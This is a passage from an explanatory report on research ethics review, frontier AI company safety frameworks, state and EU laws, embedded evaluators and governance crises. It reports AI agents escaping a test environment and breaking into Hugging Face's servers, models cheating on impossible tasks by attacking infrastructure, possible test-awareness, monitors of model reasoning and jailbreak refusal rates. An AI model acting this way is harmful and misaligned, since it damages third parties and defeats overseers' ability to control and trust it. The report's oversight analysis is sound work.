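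The study could also have missed the strongest effects of a flag. It found no later version of 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some authors may have given up for technical reasons, some may still be revising, and the search probably missed some later versions. If authors had abandoned one in twenty of these projects because of the flag, that would be about 70 projects, nearly as many as the 76 that visibly improved. The study also leaves out about 640 flagged ICLR papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn. Conferences have the most power over papers they are about to accept, as the eight conditional acceptances at NeurIPS show.

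The biggest gap is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody has measured how often authors change their methods in response to technical criticism after a rejection. A rate of 60% would mean they treat ethics as much less important than technical problems, while 20% would mean they treat the two alike. Comparing the flagged papers with similar unflagged ones would also show how many of the 76 teams would have made the same changes anyway.

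The study is therefore good evidence that a reviewer's flag on a rejected paper seldom leads to a visible change in the research. It is much weaker evidence that authors don't care about ethics, or that expert ethics review fails. Many of these papers may never have received expert review.

### How computer security handles the problem

Computer security researchers often have to attack systems to learn how to defend them, so their conferences have had to deal with ethical problems that IRBs handle badly. In one project, researchers tested whether they could slip flawed code into Linux, the widely used operating system, without telling its maintainers. During peer review, someone advised the researchers to contact their IRB. The board decided the project did not count as research on people, and a leading conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, accepted the paper. The researchers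 withdrew it after a public outcry.

Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, say that peer reviewers have caught problems that IRBs did not flag. They base this on past cases but did not measure how often it happens. The Linux case supports them only in part, because the reviewers raised the question but the conference still accepted the paper. By then, the researchers had already experimented on the maintainers without their knowledge.

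Security conferences responded by setting up research ethics committees to examine flagged papers. In 2025, USENIX Security also began requiring every submission to discuss ethics and gave authors an extra page for it. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 839 of the 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024, the year before that change. Most of those 839 were theoretical or proposed better designs and defences. Of the 116 papers that involved people, 102 discussed ethics.

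The team also interviewed 24 security researchers, many of whom had reviewed papers themselves. Several had dropped ideas before starting because they could find no ethical way to pursue them. Comparing two versions of a paper misses these dropped ideas, so a study like Nishi's will underestimate how much researchers' own scruples affect their work. However, the interviews may overstate this effect, because everyone in the sample had agreed to talk about ethics and most people are more willing to describe bad ideas they gave up than ones they carried out.

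Reviewers told the team that they could judge only what authors chose to write, and one said it was impossible to tell from a paper whether the research itself had been ethical. Reviewers can also make wrong assumptions. An apparently American reviewer caused problems for one participant's study by assuming that students share bedrooms, which they did not at that university.

### Earlier review and flags that follow the paper

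Nishi and colleagues propose that authors should tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flag and say whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then look at the paper. The other reviewers would not learn where the authors had submitted it before or what scores it got.

This separation is necessary because NeurIPS tells its reviewers not to look for earlier reviews of a paper, which could reveal who wrote it. The ethics reviews would also take a lot of work. About three quarters of flagged papers at ICLR are rejected or withdrawn, which would be roughly 800 of the 1,100 flagged in 2026. If all of them went to other conferences, with two ethics reviewers per paper and five papers per reviewer, those conferences would need about 320 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS recruited 396 for its entire 2023 conference.

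Mistaken flags would also follow authors from one conference to the next, and authors could avoid the rule by choosing a conference that had not adopted it. Passing on only the concerns that an ethics reviewer had confirmed would be fairer and take less work. But conferences would then have to check the flags on papers they are about to reject, which ICLR did not make a priority in 2023.

The other main proposal is to review projects before the work begins. Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences could require an ethics submission while authors can still change how they collect data. Many of the security researchers wanted something similar, such as a body that would advise people while they design a study. They did not know who would staff or pay for it.

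Early review would catch problems when they are easiest to fix, and it might have stopped the Linux experiment. But a conference would have to read plans for thousands of projects, some of which would never become papers, and authors might fear that a reviewer would steal an unpublished idea. Ethics review already strains the schedule, since ACL's *ethical review recommendations* call for at least two to three weeks of it in each review cycle. Funders are better placed to review projects early because they already read proposals before the work starts, as Stanford's Ethics and Society Review does. Conferences could reasonably begin with a voluntary service for projects that involve people, live systems or sensitive data.

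### Research that never reaches a conference

A conference can examine only the work researchers submit. Company researchers publish many papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but frontier developers usually describe their leading models in their own reports and keep many training details secret. Reviewers might see a paper on a new training method without seeing the model the company built with it. They also have less leverage over a company than over a doctoral student, because the company can post the paper online and sell the product whatever the conference decides.

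One of the security researchers, who had industry experience, thought academics were too cautious about ethics and companies "dramatically under-cautious". Another said companies usually have no ethics department to consult, and that an IRB reviewed one of that researcher's own projects only because university researchers were taking part. These are two people's impressions, and neither was talking specifically about frontier developers, which have since written safety frameworks to govern their most dangerous work.

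## Company safety frameworks and the laws behind them

In the US, no outside body has to approve the training of a frontier model. The developer decides under its own frontier safety framework, and state law mostly requires the developer to follow that framework. The protection this gives depends on who applies the framework and how easily the company can change it.

### From a threat to a decision

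Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) names threats, such as chemical and biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each. One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. Staff test models for this ability. When a model has it, the company applies safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the filters, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

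Internal experts then write a Risk Report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead. Afterwards they send their decision and the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The company publishes a redacted version of the report every three to six months.

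Some thresholds are hard to apply. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If computing power and the efficiency of its use each triple in an ordinary year, effective computing power grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, multiplying effective computing power by 81. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

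Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, keeping overall progress steady. The company says it wants to catch the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, which is a sensible aim. But Mowshowitz's worry about companies moving their thresholds applies here too. In February, Anthropic (2026) conceded in its policy's update log that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of the threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

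The tests are also uncertain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make results from one setting informative about any other. A model could therefore stay below a threshold in testing but exceed it in use.

### Who can say no

Google DeepMind's framework follows similar steps. It calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets earlier warning points, so that staff can prepare a response before a model becomes dangerous. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports that the company uses both automated tests and specialists who try to get past a model's safeguards. The three companies differ more in who makes the decision and who can overrule it.

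| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils of senior staff |
| Who appoints them | The board appoints the chief executive, and the company appoints the officer | The board appoints the chief executive, and the leadership appoints the advisory group | Google and Google DeepMind management |
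| Who can overrule them | The board | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Alphabet's management and board |
| Who appoints those people | The Trust can elect a majority of the board, and trustees choose their successors | The Foundation's board chooses its own members | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom the two founders hold about half the votes |

At all three companies, employees make the first decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have also placed above those employees people who don't have an ordinary shareholder's interest. OpenAI's committee has the clearer power. When the company restructured in 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee could halt a release even if the model met the framework's requirements.

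Anthropic's Trust usually learns of a decision after the chief executive has made it. It has to approve a Risk Report in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. The board must approve such a report too. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed the Trust to request an outside review of any Risk Report and required the Trust's approval of the reviewers. Trustees can also influence the company slowly, by choosing directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

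The power to block a decision is useful only if the people who hold it know when to use it. Directors rely mostly on information from the staff whose decisions they oversee, and a committee member who reads a summary of the tests is unlikely to notice what the tests missed.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It applied the framework's highest level, "Critical", for the first time in 2026. A model that reaches this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

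A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for its upcoming model Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, confirmed the designation on 1 September, and the company began releasing the model two days later.

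Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

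The first condition refers to "many" systems, but the published examples involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued on that basis that Astra fell just short of the condition, but it did not. This is good evidence that a framework can lead a developer to an inconvenient conclusion about its own product.

Because of this conclusion, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's training and release while it strengthened its protections. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI at first restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It also warned ordinary users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*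 (2026).

It is harder to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's tests of tricks for getting forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten different tricks would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why refusals at this rate would not be enough on their own. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers to detect abuse and monitors suspicious accounts more closely.

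OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It gave the model very hard or impossible security tasks that it could cheat on by attacking the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a limited number of tests can miss occasional failures. After 100 tests with no attempts, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%, which would mean many attempts across millions of tasks. Astra might also have avoided cheating because it recognised that it was being tested.

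OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rules date largely from 2023, when models could do much less, so there are good reasons to update them. But when a company revises its rules just as a model reaches the threshold, it is hard for anyone else to tell whether the changes improve the rules or merely suit the company.

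### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the company's public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to meeting the industry-wide standard if other companies do not.

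Anthropic's reasoning closely follows the race models. It argues that the danger to the public depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while the others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic accepts that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy.

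Anthropic replaced the promise with narrower ones. If it builds a model that can automate its own research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it has a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. This requirement applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. If a rival is a month behind, the policy requires no delay, although Anthropic may still choose to pause.

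In Armstrong and colleagues' model, too, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The new rule therefore requires the least of Anthropic when the race is close, which is when the danger is greatest in the model.

Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can contain the risk, it will match their safety or delay until it can. This resembles the conditional pause in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which depends on firms seeing what their rivals do. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether its own condition is met, so the promise may have little effect unless somebody inspects every company.

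Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Someone who joined the company because it had promised to stop at a dangerous point cannot easily undo years of work there. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay defending the change, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of deception but a weaker one to the complaint about reliance, because the old policy's main promise was much easier to notice than its exceptions.

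The old promise may also have done some good. If the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is right, the promise should have slowed any competitors who believed it, though nobody knows whether any did. A company that has withdrawn one such commitment will find it harder to make the next one convincing.

OpenAI already had a similar exception in its 2025 framework, which allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

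Anthropic now puts more weight on public disclosure. It publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable" and reports on whether it meets them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these are not hard commitments, although Anthropic accepts that falling short would reflect poorly on it. By April, the company had met two goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how its data retention policies affect safeguards. Launching projects is a smaller achievement than finishing them, but the company replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

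### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. Altman said OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access". Evaluators with that access could read internal discussions and talk to staff informally, which could help them find problems that a company would not think to disclose or would prefer to hide.

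The White House accord followed on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", NPR reports. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how much an auditor may see, so a company can comply while giving auditors far less access than Altman promised.

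Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work and is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own policy similarly bars organisations that review its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in Anthropic. That rule doesn't cover embedded evaluators, but Accenture would have difficulty meeting it.

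Publication was another point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their own conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve whole texts.

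The companies reasonably worry that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival. But protecting those secrets can remove the most informative evidence, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. The table draws on OpenAI's and the assessors' descriptions, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

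| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its monitoring would notice | Six people for four months, with restrictions on which staff they can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and reward | One run at first, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
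| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is more access than outsiders usually get. METR can examine versions of the model from different points in the training run, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed scope. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation before publishing anything it learns from an employee, unless it can establish the point independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

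OpenAI's assessors still have far less access than its employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for agreeing different terms with each assessor and having the final say on much of what they investigate.

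A larger gap is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz points out. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. They probably do, since the accord requires an assessment of some safety controls. Anthropic's policy provides for a third party to review the company's compliance about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, and a company could follow them all and still make a bad decision.

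### State laws and the EU's rules

California's SB 53 is the first US law regulating frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It took effect in January 2026. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models.

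SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain how it uses outside assessors. It must also summarize for the state the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

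SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Anthropic also addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The state therefore may not be able to enforce the promises that get the most public attention, though the law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

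Companies must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may not qualify.

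California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, relying on much older law. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing. If a court agrees, published safety claims will carry legal risk even where no AI law covers them. That would encourage companies to keep their safety promises, though they might also promise less.

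The penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count the violations differently. The state also wants an order to change the company's practices and the surrender of any profits from them, which would matter much more. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

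Other state measures include Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act. The New York law takes effect in January 2027 and resembles SB 53, but it gives large developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Its penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California legislators have also tried to make outside checks more reliable. Under AB 1405, as proposed in 2025, auditors would have to enrol with a state agency before carrying out legally required AI audits, and the public could report their misconduct. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers have a defence against some lawsuits. That defence would give companies a financial reason to submit to inspection. But if companies could choose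 among certifiers, the certifiers would have a reason to be lenient so as to keep their customers.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the state laws because it requires developers to reduce risk, not only to describe how they manage it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The developer must then test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

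The Act exempts models developed and used only for scientific research. It also generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, though not testing in real-world conditions. These exemptions spare universities a good deal of paperwork, but they make less sense for a company whose unreleased agents can escape from a test. The Commission's guidance narrows the gap somewhat. It treats a model's life cycle as beginning with its main training run, so a developer that intends to sell a model in Europe cannot leave all its safety work until the end. It is less clear how the Act applies to a powerful model that a company keeps for its own research.

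### Staff who report concerns

Regulators who receive only a company's own reports need employees who can tell them when something is missing. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, a loss that even someone who cares a great deal about safety might be unable to afford. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

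OpenAI dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Altman later wrote that he wanted staff to be able to "raise concerns and feel comfortable doing so", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking companies to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts.

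Anthropic has adopted several of these ideas in its policy. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously to a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, at least one recipient must sit on the board. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

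SB 53 gives some of this protection legal force. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks for reporting a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on their response. Many other employees are not covered by SB 53's protection, but California's general whistleblower law protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

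SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. This omission became more important in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

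Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, and a company must be able to discipline people who leak secrets. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, embedded evaluators will learn less from their interviews, whatever access their contracts give them. Legislators could fix part of the problem by adding approved evaluators to the list of protected recipients and requiring the evaluators to keep trade secrets confidential.

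### How well companies keep their commitments

Few studies have checked companies' conduct against their own promises. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues graded 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. They turned each commitment into specific criteria and looked for public evidence that the company had met them. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights from theft, with 11 of them scoring zero.

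A low score in this study means that a company has not shown publicly that it kept a promise. For some promises, such as publishing reports on a model's abilities, that amounts to breaking the promise. But a company may have good security and choose not to describe it because the details could help a thief. The study also graded companies on the White House commitments, not on their own safety frameworks, most of which are newer and more specific.

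In 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues graded the frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. Twelve companies scored between 8% and 35%. These scores measure how well the companies wrote their rules, not how carefully they behave or whether they follow those rules.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and no other company scored above a D. The experts use public documents and the companies' replies to a questionnaire. In the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, OpenAI reported that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release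 candidates. The testers can confirm such a claim, but the panel has no independent way to check what a company leaves out. The institute's own views may also affect which practices it asks about.

Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which it had not fully met the letter of its policy. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and in some others it had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that none of the four posed more than minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The disclosure is to its credit, though a missed deadline is easy to admit. Weak tests are more serious because they can make a dangerous model look safe.

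Larger promises can be impossible for outsiders to check. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of its computing power to safety research. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that work, said after resigning in 2024 that the company had not kept the promise. Altman reaffirmed it in response. An auditor would have needed OpenAI's computing records and an agreed definition of safety research to settle the matter.

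## Cases in which company boards and safety rules were tested

Case reports record what people at AI companies did when something went wrong, including what warnings they had and how long the company took to tell anyone. They are poor evidence of how often things go wrong, because outsiders hear only about disclosed cases. Companies usually have nothing to announce when an engineer stops a dangerous test in time, so nobody knows how many such cases there are to compare with the failures.

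California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how many incidents are not made public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to the state, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 loss-of-control incidents by 16 November 2026 but had told investigators of more than 80. By that count, the public knew of at most about a third. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. The count may also make OpenAI look worse than competitors that searched their records less thoroughly. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

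### Google's ethics council and Timnit Gebru

In March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of its AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, as Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox*.

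The council had no power to stop a project, so its early closure is weak evidence on whether outside oversight can work. But it does show that a company can abolish an advisory body with almost no consequences. Google also needed nobody else's consent in February 2025, when it dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons from the principles that the council was supposed to help it apply.

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020, she and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases in their training data. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She set conditions for staying and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. In December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru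 says the company fired her.

Google required its researchers to get internal approval before publishing a paper. Jeff Dean, then head of its AI research, said that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Those criticisms could be fair, but Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said publicly that the company had checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. Reuters reported the same month that Google had added a further review for "sensitive topics" and on at least three occasions had asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

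A review meant to stop leaks can therefore also limit criticism, especially when managers decide case by case how strictly to apply it. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. The paper came out the following month and was widely read, so Google did not suppress it. The greater harm was probably to the researchers who stayed and had to decide what they could safely write next. Gebru founded an independent research institute in December 2021.

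### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. On paper, this board was a strong safeguard. The directors owed their duty to OpenAI's mission, not its investors, and any four of the six could dismiss the chief executive without anyone else's approval. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman less than a week after his removal, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

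Many people saw Sam Altman's firing and return as OpenAI's chief executive as a victory of commerce over safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded that the board fired him because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board's distrust was also a safety concern, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

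The employees' motives are also hard to judge. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. But the directors never gave the staff a specific reason for the dismissal, so even an employee who cared deeply about safety had little reason to accept the company's likely collapse. The case does show that the legal right to dismiss a chief executive is of limited use when the staff can leave together and a rich company will hire them. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. A board committee can now halt a release, a narrower power that the staff are perhaps less likely to revolt against.

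### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, hundreds of AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's main public account is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model chiefly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a committee that approves releases would have had no decision to make about it.

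The test environment should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI also had software that reads the reasoning a model writes as it works and looks for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs, but not on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

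A test of what a model can do is misleading if filters and instructions hold the model back, so there was a reason to test with fewer safeguards. OpenAI found afterwards that the standard setup of its public product could make models more than a hundred times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. But monitoring can leave a model's abilities unchanged, so the need for an accurate test doesn't explain why monitoring was off. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored the agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

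Staff also had several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports California's allegation that OpenAI mistook the activity for part of the test. This would be an understandable mistake, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to look for weaknesses, but it would also mean that staff found an attack hardest to recognise in the kind of test most likely to produce one.

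On 4 July, the agents' activity disabled an internal service. The security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response did not know what their colleagues had seen in May. By 11 July, the agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its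 models on 20 July and announced this on 21 July.

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. The two accounts differ on how OpenAI found out, but in both, Hugging Face detected the intruders before OpenAI, which was testing them, knew it had lost control of them.

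The agents did limited damage. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reports. Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets and no other customer content. California says the repairs took the company's security team two weeks. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

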